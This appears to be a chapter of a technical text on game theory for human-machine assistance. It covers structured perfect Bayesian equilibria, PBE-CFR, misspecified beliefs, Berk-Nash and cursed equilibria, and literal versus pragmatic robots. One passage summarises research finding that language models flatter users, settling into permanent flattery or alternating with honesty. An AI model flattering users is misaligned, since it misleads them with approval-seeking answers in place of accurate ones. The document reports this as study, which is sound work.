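A single planner can solve an assistance game because the players share payoffs, and the dual game works because its players' payoffs are opposed. In the running example, payoffs are neither shared nor opposed. Solving one round took a few lines of algebra, but the obvious method for many rounds, backward induction, is hard to apply. Given enough time, one could use backward induction to solve chess by finding the best last move in every position, then the best move before it, and so on back to the start. This works because the value of a chess position doesn't depend on how the players reached it.

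When the human's type is hidden, the value of the last round depends on what the machine believes when that round begins. If the machine has just seen the human pick Manual, its belief depends on how many novices it expected to pick Manual in the first round. But that proportion is part of the first-round strategy, which backward induction hasn't computed yet.

One could instead solve for every round at once, but the problem grows very quickly. Each round of the running example has two modes and two replies, so the number of histories quadruples each round. Each history has six unknowns: two for the human's strategy, two for the machine's, and two beliefs.

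| Rounds | Histories at which the human picks a mode | Numbers to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 30 |
| 5 | 341 | 2,046 |
| 10 | 349,525 | 2,097,150 |
| 20 | about 367 billion | about 2.2 trillion |

### Replacing the history with a belief

The common-information method makes long games manageable by discarding most of the history. All players see the same actions, so they can all compute the same belief about the human's type. Each player then chooses actions using only this public belief and their own private type. Vasal and colleagues call a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in such strategies a structured PBE.

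The coordinator in an assistance game also worked with a public belief and a rule from types to actions, but it chose the rules for both players. Here each player chooses their own, and neither may want to change it. The calculation has a backward pass and a forward pass:

1. Start with the last round. For every belief the machine might hold, find a rule γ that gives each type's action probabilities, and a reply for the machine, such that neither player wants to switch.
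2. Record what each type earns at each belief. Call this V(θ, μ).
3. Move back one round and repeat, adding the recorded values to the immediate payoffs.
4. After reaching the first round, start from the prior and go forward. Look up the rules for the current belief, update the belief after each action, and look up the rules for the new belief.

The backward pass has to cover every possible belief because nobody knows yet which ones will occur. The forward pass then produces an ordinary strategy and a belief for every history.

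For one informed human and one machine, suppose the type is fixed and the players don't see their payoffs until the end. Write μ_a for the belief that Bayes' rule gives after action a, starting from μ and assuming the human follows γ*. In round t, the human's rule must satisfy, for every type θ,

γ*(· | θ) ∈ argmax over γ(· | θ) of Σ_a γ(a | θ) · { Σ_r σ_M(r | μ_a) · u_H(θ, a, r) + V_{t+1}(θ, μ_a) }

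The machine's reply σ_M(· | μ_a) must maximize its expected payoff in the current round under μ_a. It can ignore later rounds, because its reply reveals nothing about the type and so can't change the belief on which later play depends. (If the machine's payoff depended on the human's action as well as their type, its reply would have to depend on that action too.)

The rule γ* appears on both sides of the condition because it determines the beliefs μ_a on the right, so the condition defines a fixed point rather than an ordinary maximization. The human faces a standard planning problem only once the update rule is fixed, which is why Vasal and colleagues hold it fixed when they test deviations.

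With two types, the belief is a single number. If we approximate it by 101 evenly spaced values, ten rounds require solving 1,010 small problems and twenty rounds require 2,020. Adding types increases the work much faster than adding rounds. With ten types and the same spacing, each round has more than four trillion possible beliefs.

### The running example played twice

Suppose the human and the machine play the running example twice and add up their payoffs. The prior probability of an expert is 0.4. We also need a rule for unexpected actions, so we set the belief in "expert" to zero after a mode that no type was expected to pick.

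The last round is the one-round game from before, with the machine's belief at that point as the prior. If that belief is above 1/2, the game has two equilibria, and we choose the one in which everyone picks Manual.

| Belief at the start of the last round | Play in the last round | Expert's payoff | Novice's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Novices pick Guided; the machine always steps in | 1 | 1 |
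| Between 0 and 1/2 | Experts and some novices pick Manual; the machine defers to half of them | 2 | 1 |
| Exactly 1/2 | Everyone picks Manual; the machine defers to half | 2 | 1 |
| Above 1/2 | Everyone picks Manual; the machine defers | 3 | 2 |

(The expert's payoff in the first row is for an expert whom the machine has wrongly ruled out. They pick Manual, and the machine steps in anyway.)

The totals below show a novice's payoff over both rounds if experts pick Manual in the first round, for different shares of novices who copy them.

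| Share of novices who copy | Belief after Manual | Novice's total from Manual | Novice's total from Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 1/3 | 0.667 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 2d + 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Here d is the probability that the machine defers at a belief of 1/2. At a share of 2/3, the two totals are equal if d = 1/2, so this is a solution. An expert gets 4 from Manual and would get only 1 from Guided, since the machine would then take them for a novice in both rounds.

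The forward pass starts with a belief of 0.4. With probability 0.8 the machine sees Manual, and its belief rises to 0.5. In the second round everyone who picked Manual picks it again, and the machine defers to half of them. With probability 0.2 the machine sees Guided, its belief falls to zero, and it steps in twice. Over the two rounds an expert earns 4, a novice 2 and the machine 1.2, double the one-round payoffs.

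The first round has at least one other solution, in which everyone picks Guided. An expert who picked Manual would get the right mode, but the machine would conclude that they were a novice and step in twice. That expert would earn 1 + 1 = 2, the same total as if they picked Guided now and earned the usual 2 in the next round. This solution depends entirely on our rule for unexpected actions. If the belief stayed at 0.4 after an unexpected Manual, the expert would earn 1 + 2 = 3 by switching to Manual.

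The same method works for games that never end, if later payoffs count for less. One equation then has to determine both the values V and the rules. Vasal and colleagues numerically solved an example in which two players repeatedly decide whether to pay for something that benefits both by 1. Each privately knows whether paying costs them 0.2 or 1.2. When the future matters enough, a low-cost player sometimes refuses to pay in order to look like a high-cost one, so that the other will pay instead. Even so, with each round worth 95% of the one before, the players nearly always learned each other's costs within a few rounds. A low-cost player averaged between 0.865 and 0.894 per round. Two such players could get 0.9 each by perfectly coordinating who pays, and 0.81 by each deciding at random.

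### Two ways to handle the update rule

Ouyang and colleagues developed a similar method, which differs mainly in how it chooses the update rule. They begin each backward step with a candidate rule for updating beliefs. Fixing that rule turns the current round into a one-shot game with private information, and they look for an equilibrium of that game. The rule and the equilibrium strategies are a solution only if applying Bayes' rule to the strategies gives back the same update rule. After an unexpected action, the method allows any belief that gives no weight to states the signaling-free belief excludes.

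Vasal and colleagues fix in advance a rule for updating beliefs after an action that no type was expected to take. They keep the old belief, adjusted only for possible changes in the type. They prove that their procedure can generate every structured PBE, but note that a different rule for unexpected actions would produce different equilibria.

This choice can determine whether the game has a solution. In a single round of the running example with a prior of 0.9, each of the two equilibria requires a belief of 1/2 or lower after the unused mode. If the machine keeps its belief at 0.9 instead, neither remains an equilibrium and the game has no solution. The approach of Ouyang and colleagues allows the belief to fall to zero after Guided, which restores the Manual equilibrium.

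Their model also includes noisy public observations of each player's private state and a public state that can change over time. When players act, they may use the current public state, the ordinary belief and the signaling-free belief. But both methods assume that the players' private states are independent, given what everyone has seen.

When players' private types are not independent, players may need beliefs about each other's beliefs. Suppose a human and a machine each privately receive noisy readings of whether a part is faulty. The machine has to estimate the human's belief about the part, the human has to estimate the machine's estimate of that belief, and so on. *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* (Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, 2020) shows that this chain stops at the second step if the readings are independent given the part's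 true state. Each player can then work out their belief about the other's belief from their own belief and a public one.

### When no structured equilibrium exists

Every finite game of this kind has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium but may not have a structured one. The usual existence proofs require payoffs to vary continuously with strategies. In the running example, a novice's last-round payoff jumps from 1 to 2 as the belief passes 1/2, so a tiny change in how many novices copy can change the value of copying by 1. Ouyang and colleagues found similar jumps in a game between two transmitters that share a radio channel.

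They proved existence for games in which players' private information doesn't affect their own payoffs and their actions don't affect how the system changes. Cheap talk is one example. In the equilibrium they constructed, nobody's actions reveal any private information. They conjectured that an equilibrium of their kind exists in general.

The conjecture is false. In *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing*, Tang, Tavafoghi and colleagues (2021) found a game that has no equilibrium in which players rely only on such compressed information. They explain that, in general, the full history lets players calibrate their strategies more finely. A small change to the running example shows how this can happen.

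Suppose the prior is 0.4 and there is one round. Before it starts, everyone sees a coin toss. Guided is worth 1 to a novice after heads, as usual, and 1.5 after tails. The earlier solution gives a belief of 1/2 after Manual in both cases, but the machine must defer to half of Manual users after heads and to three-quarters of them after tails. By the time it replies, the coin no longer affects anything that remains to be decided. A machine whose reply depends only on its belief has to use the same probability in both cases, and no single probability works for both. The game has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but the machine's reply must depend on the coin toss as well as on its belief.

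*Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (Vasal, 2020) argues that a structured equilibrium always exists. The proof gives every action a small positive probability and then lets those probabilities shrink to zero. It relies on the set of structured strategies being closed, meaning that a limit of such strategies is also structured, but this isn't true in general. Two histories can lead to different beliefs all along the sequence and to the same belief in the limit. A structured strategy can respond differently to the two histories while the beliefs differ, but it must respond identically in the limit, where they are the same. The conclusion also conflicts with the one-round game at a prior of 0.9, which fits the paper's model and update rule but has no solution.

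In *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions*, Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2023) extend the method to games where players don't see each other's actions. They had made the conjecture, but now acknowledge that equilibria of this kind may not exist. Their procedure finds one if every backward step has a solution, and they give an example in which every step does. Vasal mentions that such equilibria do exist in one broad class, zero-sum games.

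### What a safer summary would keep

In *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*, Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024) look for summaries of the history that don't have these problems. They consider only summaries that one can compute without knowing anyone's strategy, such as the latest observation or a count of past actions. This excludes the public belief, which depends on the strategy the human is supposed to follow.

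The paper defines two kinds of sufficient information. If players use mutually sufficient information, at least one sequential equilibrium exists. If they use unilaterally sufficient information, a stronger requirement, they can achieve every sequential equilibrium payoff of the original game. They may still lose some payoffs that are possible only under weak PBE, which places looser requirements on beliefs.

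These guarantees don't help much with the running example. Players can safely forget the parts of their private history that no longer matter, but a human with a fixed type has no such history. All the difficulty comes from the public record of modes and replies. Tang and colleagues leave open whether any summary that depends on strategies, as a belief does, can guarantee an equilibrium.

Even where a structured equilibrium exists, the method may miss other equilibria. In the two-round example, suppose the machine defers only a third of the time when someone picks Manual in the first round. In the second round, it defers half the time if it deferred before and three-quarters of the time if it stepped in. A novice who copies then expects 2/3 from the first round and 4/3 from the second, for the same total of 2. This is an equilibrium, but the backward pass can't find it, because the machine's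 belief is 1/2 in both cases and a structured strategy must treat them alike.

Here the missing equilibrium differs only in when the machine defers, and everyone's expected total payoff is the same. In other games the loss is larger. Ouyang and colleagues point to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players can sustain cooperation by punishing past betrayals. A strategy that ignores history with no direct effect on later payoffs can't punish those betrayals. Ouyang and colleagues regard the simpler equilibria as more plausible in practice, which is reasonable for a machine with limited memory but less obvious for people, because they do hold grudges.

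### PBE-CFR

A different approach keeps the full game tree and improves the strategies gradually. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* adapts counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a standard method for solving games such as poker. CFR plays the game against itself many times. At each information set, it keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better each action would have done than the strategy it used. In the next iteration, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets.

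Suppose the machine has seen Manual, assigns probability 0.4 to the human being an expert, and currently defers half the time. Stepping in would earn 0.6 and deferring 0.4, so it earns 0.5 on average, and the regrets are 0.1 for stepping in and −0.1 for deferring. On the next iteration the machine always steps in. If novices respond by copying less, the regrets shift back toward deferring.

Ordinary CFR multiplies these regrets by the probability that the other player's choices lead to the information set. If nobody picks Manual, the weight is zero, so a threat to lock out anyone who does causes no regret. Nash equilibrium has the same weakness. The new algorithm, PBE-CFR, removes the weight and evaluates each action as if play had reached that point, using the belief held there. Under any belief, locking someone out earns less than stepping in, so the regret for locking out can never become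 positive while the machine might still do it.

Each iteration has two parts. The algorithm first goes through the whole tree, updating regrets and strategies under the current beliefs. It then repairs the beliefs to fit the new strategies:

- At information sets that the strategies can reach, it applies Bayes' rule.
- Elsewhere, it ranks the possible positions by plausibility, following Bonanno's definition of consistency. It divides the probability equally among the most plausible positions and gives the others zero.

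At the end, the algorithm averages the strategies from all iterations and repairs the beliefs once more. Dividing the probability equally is simple but doesn't account for the prior or the players' incentives. Suppose everyone is expected to pick Manual, and the strategies give no basis for considering one type more likely to deviate than the other. If a user unexpectedly picks Guided, the machine assigns probability 1/2 to each type, even if nine in ten users are experts.

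The paper proves that for two-player zero-sum games the result approaches a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. After T iterations, the regret at any information set is at most the range of the player's payoffs times the number of available actions, divided by √T. With two actions, it takes 40,000 iterations to guarantee a regret of at most 1% of the payoff range. The proof needs more support for its claim that the regret of the average strategy is "by definition" no larger than the average regret over all iterations. Because the beliefs change between iterations, this isn't obvious.

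The theorem doesn't cover the running example, which isn't zero-sum. The running time also grows with the size of the tree. Ten rounds of the running example have over two million possible endings, and every iteration would have to visit all of them. But PBE-CFR doesn't require the players to forget anything, so the coin in the earlier example poses no special problem.

### Accuracy and speed outside zero-sum games

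The paper reports tests of the algorithm on about 2,000 non-zero-sum games based on the card game Goofspiel. In each round, chance draws an outcome that neither player sees. The first player acts, the second sees that action and responds, and both then receive rewards that depend on the outcome. The games were simplified and came in two sizes, with four or five possible outcomes at the start.

For each solution, the researchers found the information set where the player could gain the most by changing one action. The table gives the average of these largest gains. Total payoffs in the games were around 10.

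| Iterations | Four outcomes | Five outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

The remaining gains are about a thousandth of a typical payoff, which is small enough for most purposes. But running ten times as many iterations reduced them by only 30% in the smaller games and 15% in the larger ones. If they had shrunk as fast as the zero-sum bound, they would have fallen by more than two-thirds. The algorithm may be settling near an equilibrium without converging to it.

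These games also leave out the hardest part of the problem, which is that a player can reveal or conceal a private type. The hidden fact is a chance event that neither player has seen, so neither has a private type. Good results on these games are therefore weak evidence of how well the algorithm would handle novices who copy experts.

PBE-CFR usually took longer than ordinary CFR on the same games, but the times were of the same order of magnitude. Earlier programs could find sequential equilibria by solving systems of polynomial equations, though only in small games.

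The researchers also used PBE-CFR inside a larger program that builds a simplified model of a complicated game by adding new strategies step by step. The solver's current solution determines which strategies the program looks for next. PBE-CFR mostly led to better models than ordinary CFR in another Goofspiel variant. Neither solver had a clear advantage in a bargaining game where players privately know how much they value the items and what outside offer they will get if talks fail. The researchers suggest this is because players could disclose whether their outside offer was high or low, which left little hidden information in much of the simplified game.

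## When the machine's model of the human is wrong

Equilibrium requires the machine to have a correct model of how each type of human behaves. In practice a designer supplies that model, and it can be wrong in three ways. The prior may leave out the person's real type, as when an intruder uses a system built for experts and novices. The likelihoods may be wrong, so the machine expects experts to pick Manual more often than they do. Or the machine may misjudge what the person knows about its belief. Someone who thinks the machine already takes them for an expert has no reason to prove it, and a machine that doesn't account for this will misread their choices.

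If the machine misjudges what the person knows, it will also get the likelihoods wrong. Data on past users may not correct this error, because those users acted on their own beliefs about the machine they were facing.

### When data lead to the truth

Suppose a person keeps choosing between the two modes, each time independently, and takes action a with true frequency q(a). Each choice adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the machine's log odds. Over many choices, the average change per choice approaches

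Σ_a q(a) · ln [σ_H(a | expert) / σ_H(a | novice)] = K(novice) − K(expert)

where

K(θ) = Σ_a q(a) · ln [q(a) / σ_H(a | θ)]

K(θ) is the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, between how the person acts and how the machine expects type θ to act. It is zero if the two match exactly and positive otherwise.

If the person is an expert and the likelihoods are right, K(expert) is zero. As long as K(novice) is positive, the log odds grow without limit and the machine's belief approaches certainty. Convergence to the truth therefore requires a positive prior on the true type, correct likelihoods, and types that behave differently. If each type picks the suitable mode 80% of the time, as assumed earlier, the evidence grows by an average of 3.6 decibans per choice, whereas in a pooling equilibrium it doesn't grow at all.

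If the model is wrong, K may be positive for every type, and the odds move towards the type with the smallest K. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that the belief ends up confined to a set that depends on the model, the prior's range and the true frequencies. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk with the first study of this question and noticing the link to relative entropy. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters.

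When more than one type ties for the closest fit, the belief may never settle. Suppose an intruder picks between two modes at random, but the machine's model includes only experts, who pick one mode 80% of the time, and novices, who pick the other mode 80% of the time. Both types fit equally badly, so each choice is equally likely to multiply or divide the odds by 4. If the odds start even, there is a 76% chance that after 100 choices the belief will put more than 99% on one type. The belief will also keep swinging between the two types forever. Nothing in the belief shows that neither type fits, because Bayes' rule compares the types only with each other.

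### Growing more confident in the wrong type

A machine with wrong likelihoods can become certain of the wrong type even if its prior includes the right one. Suppose nine users in ten are experts, and the machine expects experts to pick Manual 99% of the time and novices 60%. The novice figure is correct, but experts actually pick Manual 85% of the time. The table shows the machine's belief about an expert whose choices match that rate exactly.

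| Choices seen | Guided choices among them | Belief in expert, assuming 99% | Belief in expert, assuming 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.994 |
| 40 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.9997 |
| 60 | 9 | 0.004 | 0.99999 |

The novice model fits real experts better than the expert model does, with a K of 0.15 against 0.28, even though the true rate of 85% is closer to 99% than to 60%. This is because relative entropy is large when a model treats common events as nearly impossible. Each Manual choice multiplies the odds on an expert by only 1.65, while each Guided choice divides them by 40. It takes more than seven Manual choices to offset one Guided choice, and real experts make fewer than six, on average, for each Guided choice.

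The machine can avoid this without knowing the exact rate. If it assumed that experts pick Manual 95% of the time, K(expert) would fall to 0.07 and the belief would converge to the truth. Any assumed rate between 60% and about 97% would work. Overestimating how often experts choose something other than Manual is safer here than underestimating it.

### Equilibria that ask less of beliefs

In a game, the frequencies q(a) are not fixed, because people respond to the machine. If the machine wrongly concludes that someone is a novice and starts intervening, that person may choose differently, which changes the data and possibly the best-fitting type. Economists have defined several kinds of equilibrium for players whose beliefs are imperfect in this way.

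| Concept | What beliefs must get right | What it drops from consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming equilibrium | Everything that happens on path | Knowledge of what others would do off path |
| Berk-Nash equilibrium | The closest fit that the player's model allows | Correct predictions on path |
| Cursed equilibrium | How common each type and each action is | Some or all of the link between type and action |

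**Self-confirming equilibrium.** In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (1993) require each player to respond optimally to beliefs that need to be correct only along the path of play. Suppose 90% of users are experts, everyone picks Guided, and the machine defers. It would also defer after Manual, but users believe that it would step in. Nobody tries Manual, so nobody discovers the mistake, and experts get 2 when they could get 3. A single expert who tried Manual could discover it. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out this mistake because it requires users to know the machine's whole strategy. The intuitive criterion doesn't, because it restricts the machine's belief after Manual, which is already sensible, and not the users' belief about the machine.

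Experimenting is not always enough to correct a player's belief, because the true model may not be among those the player can consider. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) studies players with such limited sets of models. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given a belief that includes only the models in the player's set with the smallest relative entropy to the true distribution of outcomes. This measure weights outcomes by how often the player's own strategy produces them, so actions the player never takes do not restrict the belief. Every finite game in their framework has such an equilibrium.

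In one of their examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10, and average sales are 34 at the lower price and 2 at the higher. The seller assumes that demand follows a straight line, but the range of lines it considers excludes the true one. If it always charges 2, the best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 at the higher price. That would bring in 100 instead of 68, so the seller raises the price. If it always charges 10, every best-fitting line predicts more revenue at 2. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36. It then expects revenue of about 67 at either price, but the true averages are 68 at 2 and 20 at 10. Trying both prices doesn't correct the error, because the seller never considers the true demand line.

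A wrong model can also be harmless. In the running example, with a prior of 0.4, suppose the machine assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to pick the mode that suits them. Its payoff after each game reveals the user's type, so it can estimate that rate. If all experts and two-thirds of novices pick Manual, 60% of users are in the suitable mode. Using this estimate, the machine's belief in "expert" is 1/2 after Manual, which is correct, and 0.31 after Guided, where the correct value is zero. The machine would step in after Guided with either belief, so behavior is the same as in the perfect Bayesian equilibrium and the machine earns 0.6. The literal machine earned only 0.4 because it never revised its fixed rate of 80%.

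Esponda and Pouzo also show that if some model in the player's set matches the truth, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is self-confirming. If the data also determine the consequences of every action, including actions the player doesn't take, it is a Nash equilibrium.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use a related idea to explain why language models flatter users. They start with all possible actions, work out which beliefs could best fit the data those actions would generate, and remove any action that none of those beliefs could justify. They then repeat this with the remaining actions until no more can be removed. The surviving actions include any that a learner could keep cycling between. In their analysis, a language model that can't tell approval from accuracy may flatter users permanently or alternate between flattery and honesty. They report matching patterns in six model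 families. But their theory treats the user as a fixed source of feedback, so it doesn't cover a user who changes tactics after working out how the machine responds.

**Cursed equilibrium.** Eyster and Rabin proposed this concept in 2005 for players who underestimate how much others' actions depend on private information. A cursed machine's belief after action a is a mixture:

μ_χ(θ | h, a) = χ · μ_χ(θ | h) + (1 − χ) · [the result of Bayes' rule]

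where χ is between 0 and 1. At χ = 1 the machine is fully cursed and learns nothing from the mode. Esponda and Pouzo show that full cursedness is a case of Berk-Nash equilibrium, for a player whose model treats actions and private information as independent.

Partial cursedness can raise the machine's payoff in the running example. With χ = 1/2 and a prior of 0.4, the machine is indifferent after Manual only if experts make up 60% of Manual users, since the average of 0.4 and 0.6 is 1/2. In equilibrium, four-ninths of novices therefore copy experts, instead of two-thirds. The machine still defers to half of Manual users, but it now earns 0.67 instead of 0.6. Updating too little on the mode works like the promise to defer to 49% of Manual users, except that the machine sees no gain from deviating. If χ is above 5/6, however, the machine steps in every time and earns 0.6 again.

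Eyster and Rabin's definition covers games with a single round of moves. Fong, Lin and Palfrey's cursed sequential equilibrium extends it to longer games by applying the mixture after every action, as in the formula above. A single action can then never rule out a type, because the type keeps at least a fraction χ of its previous probability. In Cohen and Li's sequential cursed equilibrium, by contrast, players learn from events they have observed but neglect what they could infer from hypothetical ones. That error would distort a plan made before seeing the human's mode more than a reply made afterwards.

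### Learning to play an equilibrium

None of these concepts explains how players would arrive at correct beliefs. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives a condition under which Bayesian players can learn to predict each other's play. The players repeat a game forever, each starting with a belief about the others' strategies. Each belief must be compatible with the truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to any event that has positive probability under the players' actual strategies, including events that depend on the whole infinite course of play. The players' predictions then become accurate in the long run, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

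This condition can fail even when the machine gives every finite sequence of choices positive probability. Suppose the machine assumes that a user picks Manual at some constant rate and considers every rate possible, but the user strictly alternates between Manual and Guided. The machine gives zero probability to this pattern continuing forever. It learns that the rate is 50% but never learns to predict the next choice.

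Kalai and Lehrer also assume that players know their own payoffs. In the running example the machine doesn't, since its payoff from deferring depends on the human's type. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, consider players who must learn the distribution of types as well as each other's strategies. They argue that learning rarely leads to a Nash equilibrium in which players still disagree about the prior. Intuitively, players who learn from experience how each type behaves will usually also learn how common each type is.

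Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, adapts this theory to language models. Kalai and Lehrer's players choose the best action given everything they believe, whereas Kang's agents draw one hypothesis about their opponent at random, in proportion to its probability, and respond optimally to that hypothesis. With a belief of 0.727 in "expert", such a machine would defer 73% of the time and have an expected payoff of 0.60, compared with 0.73 if it always deferred. The gap closes as the belief approaches certainty, and Kang proves that such agents still eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. The result also holds when agents must learn their own average payoffs from noisy observations. Agents that predict only the next move reach equilibria of a single round, but not those that depend on future rewards and punishments. Simulations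 with one small open model agreed with these predictions.

Kang still assumes that the agents' beliefs are compatible with the truth. John Nachbar had shown that this assumption can conflict with optimal play, because a belief broad enough to learn any strategy may leave out the optimal ones. Kang follows later work by Norman, requiring accurate predictions only along the path that play takes and excluding games where the conflict persists even there. One excluded game is matching pennies, where each player does badly if the other can predict their choice. The proof therefore leaves out some of the games in which hiding one's intentions matters most. It also applies to language models only to the extent that they update like Bayesians, and Kang relies on other studies to support that assumption.

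### Literal or pragmatic machines

A designer who doesn't know whether people will try to teach a machine has to choose how it should interpret them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is worse: treating a teacher as literal, or treating a literal person as a teacher. They prove that when human and robot share payoffs, the four possible pairs always rank in this order:

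1. Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot
2. Pedagogic human and literal robot
3. Literal human and literal robot
4. Literal human and pragmatic robot

Neighboring pairs may tie. The pragmatic robot responds optimally to the pedagogic human, so the first pair does at least as well as the second. The pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal human would, so the second pair does at least as well as the third. The literal robot responds optimally to the literal human, so replacing it with the pragmatic robot can't improve on the third pair. The proof doesn't require the human to behave optimally.

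The block game from the assistance section shows the size of the effect. Suppose the robot's prior on the wide shape is 0.2 and nobody makes mistakes.

| Average payoff | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.6 | 2 |

A literal human who wants the tall shape starts at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then wrongly infers that the human wants the wide one. In this example, the pragmatic robot is the better choice only if more than half of its users are pedagogic.

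Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on demonstrations from 60 people, which Ho and colleagues had collected in 2016. Participants crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colors was either safe or deducted 2 points, which gave eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned points only for their own route, while others also earned points for how well a learner did after watching them. The robots had to infer the rules from the route. As the theory predicts, a pragmatic robot with literal people did worse than a literal robot with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, although that difference was not statistically significant.

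Part of the reason is that teachers vary. The pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mixture of teachers, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot should still have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers had not identified.

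Giving the robot a more realistic mixture of the two human models didn't help. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can be better at predicting actions and worse at inferring goals. They prove it with an example of nine observations, three from people with one goal and six from people with another. A model that matches the action frequencies for each goal exactly gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, while a less accurate model gives them 0.148. The accurate model does worse in this example because the prior treats the goals as equally common when one is twice as common as the other. With the right prior, the accurate model gives 0.148 and the other only 0.128. Correcting one error may therefore make a machine's inferences worse if that error was offsetting another.

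*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. In the block game, people can get either shape from the pragmatic robot but only the tall one from the literal robot. The table's average of 1.2 does not show this difference. Literal people who want the wide shape get 2 from the pragmatic robot instead of 0, while those who want the tall shape average 1 instead of 2.

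Milli and Dragan compare payoffs for people who behave in a given way, while the reply concerns what people could achieve if they adapted. The ranking is the better guide for a single encounter with a stranger. Control matters more for a robot that someone uses every day, because a person who sees the robot build the wrong shape can start differently next time. The experiment couldn't test this, since participants gave their demonstrations without seeing how a robot interpreted them. The reply includes no data from people and relies on a theoretical example in which signaling doesn't reduce the person's payoff.

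### When the human cannot see the machine's belief

To teach a machine, a person needs some idea of what it already believes. In the block game, suppose the robot's prior on the wide shape is 0.2 but the person thinks it is 0.5. At 0.5, a literal robot would take a block at the side to mean "wide", so a person who wants the tall shape avoids the side. So only someone who wants the wide shape would place a block there. But a robot that assumes the person knows its real prior would expect someone who wants the tall shape to be indifferent and to choose the side half the time. Its belief in "wide" rises only to 1/3, so it builds the tall shape.

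Earlier work on pedagogic humans assumed that they could work out the robot's belief exactly. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, replace this assumption with a human who estimates the belief from the robot's behavior. In their game the robot moves first in each round. The estimate is a particle filter:

1. Start with 100 guesses at the robot's belief about the human's goal.
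2. After each round, update every guess as the robot would update its own belief.
3. When the robot next acts, weight each guess by how likely a robot with that belief would be to take that action.
4. Draw a new set of 100 guesses in proportion to the weights, and repeat.

The human then chooses by the softmax rule, valuing each action partly for its effect on what they think the robot believes. The robot can't see the human's estimate of its belief, so it plans and updates as if that estimate were correct. It therefore still makes the mistake in the block example early on, and stops only once the human's estimate matches the robot's actual belief.

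Li and colleagues compared their method with three others in a simulated kitchen and on a grid, averaging ten runs of each experiment. In the kitchen, their robot assigned a higher final probability to the human's true preference than the other methods did, and it earned the highest average reward in the larger versions, with eight or ten recipes. A method that allowed for human mistakes but not for the human's uncertainty about the robot did less well, and one that assumed a perfectly rational human did worst.

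They also varied the human's reliability β, starting the human with a random estimate of the robot's belief:

| Human's β | Rounds until the human's estimate matched the robot's belief |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never, within 500 rounds |
| 1 | About 260 |
| 5 | About 140 |
| 10 | About 80 |

Yet the robot ended up less sure of the human's true preference at β = 10 than at β = 5. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational humans teach less. A human can therefore know exactly what the robot believes and still not correct it.

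The humans in these experiments were programs that followed the softmax rule, and their behavior varied with the method being tested. When a method didn't value the two players' actions jointly, its simulated human ignored the robot's actions. Some of the new method's advantage may therefore come from a more cooperative simulated human rather than a better robot.

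## How people and language models update in practice

Laboratory experiments can separately test two requirements of the theory: that players of each type act as the equilibrium predicts, and that observers draw the right conclusions from those actions. The second is harder to test because researchers have to find out what observers believe. In *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Tingley and Wang (2010) paid 96 students to report their beliefs.

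### Reported beliefs in a crisis game

Their game represents a crisis between two states. Each player has a private value for fighting, drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution centered on zero. Player 1 either stays out, which gives both players 0, or enters. Player 2 can then give way, losing 0.3 while player 1 gains 0.5, or resist. If player 2 resists, player 1 either fights or backs down. Fighting gives each player 0.5 plus their own private value. If player 1 backs down, player 2 gains 0.5 and player 1 loses 0.1 in some sessions and 0.3 in others.

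With the low cost, every player 1 enters in equilibrium, hoping that player 2 will give way, so player 2 learns nothing from entry. With the high cost, player 1 enters only if their value is above −0.72, so entry should raise player 2's estimate of that value from 0 to 0.94.

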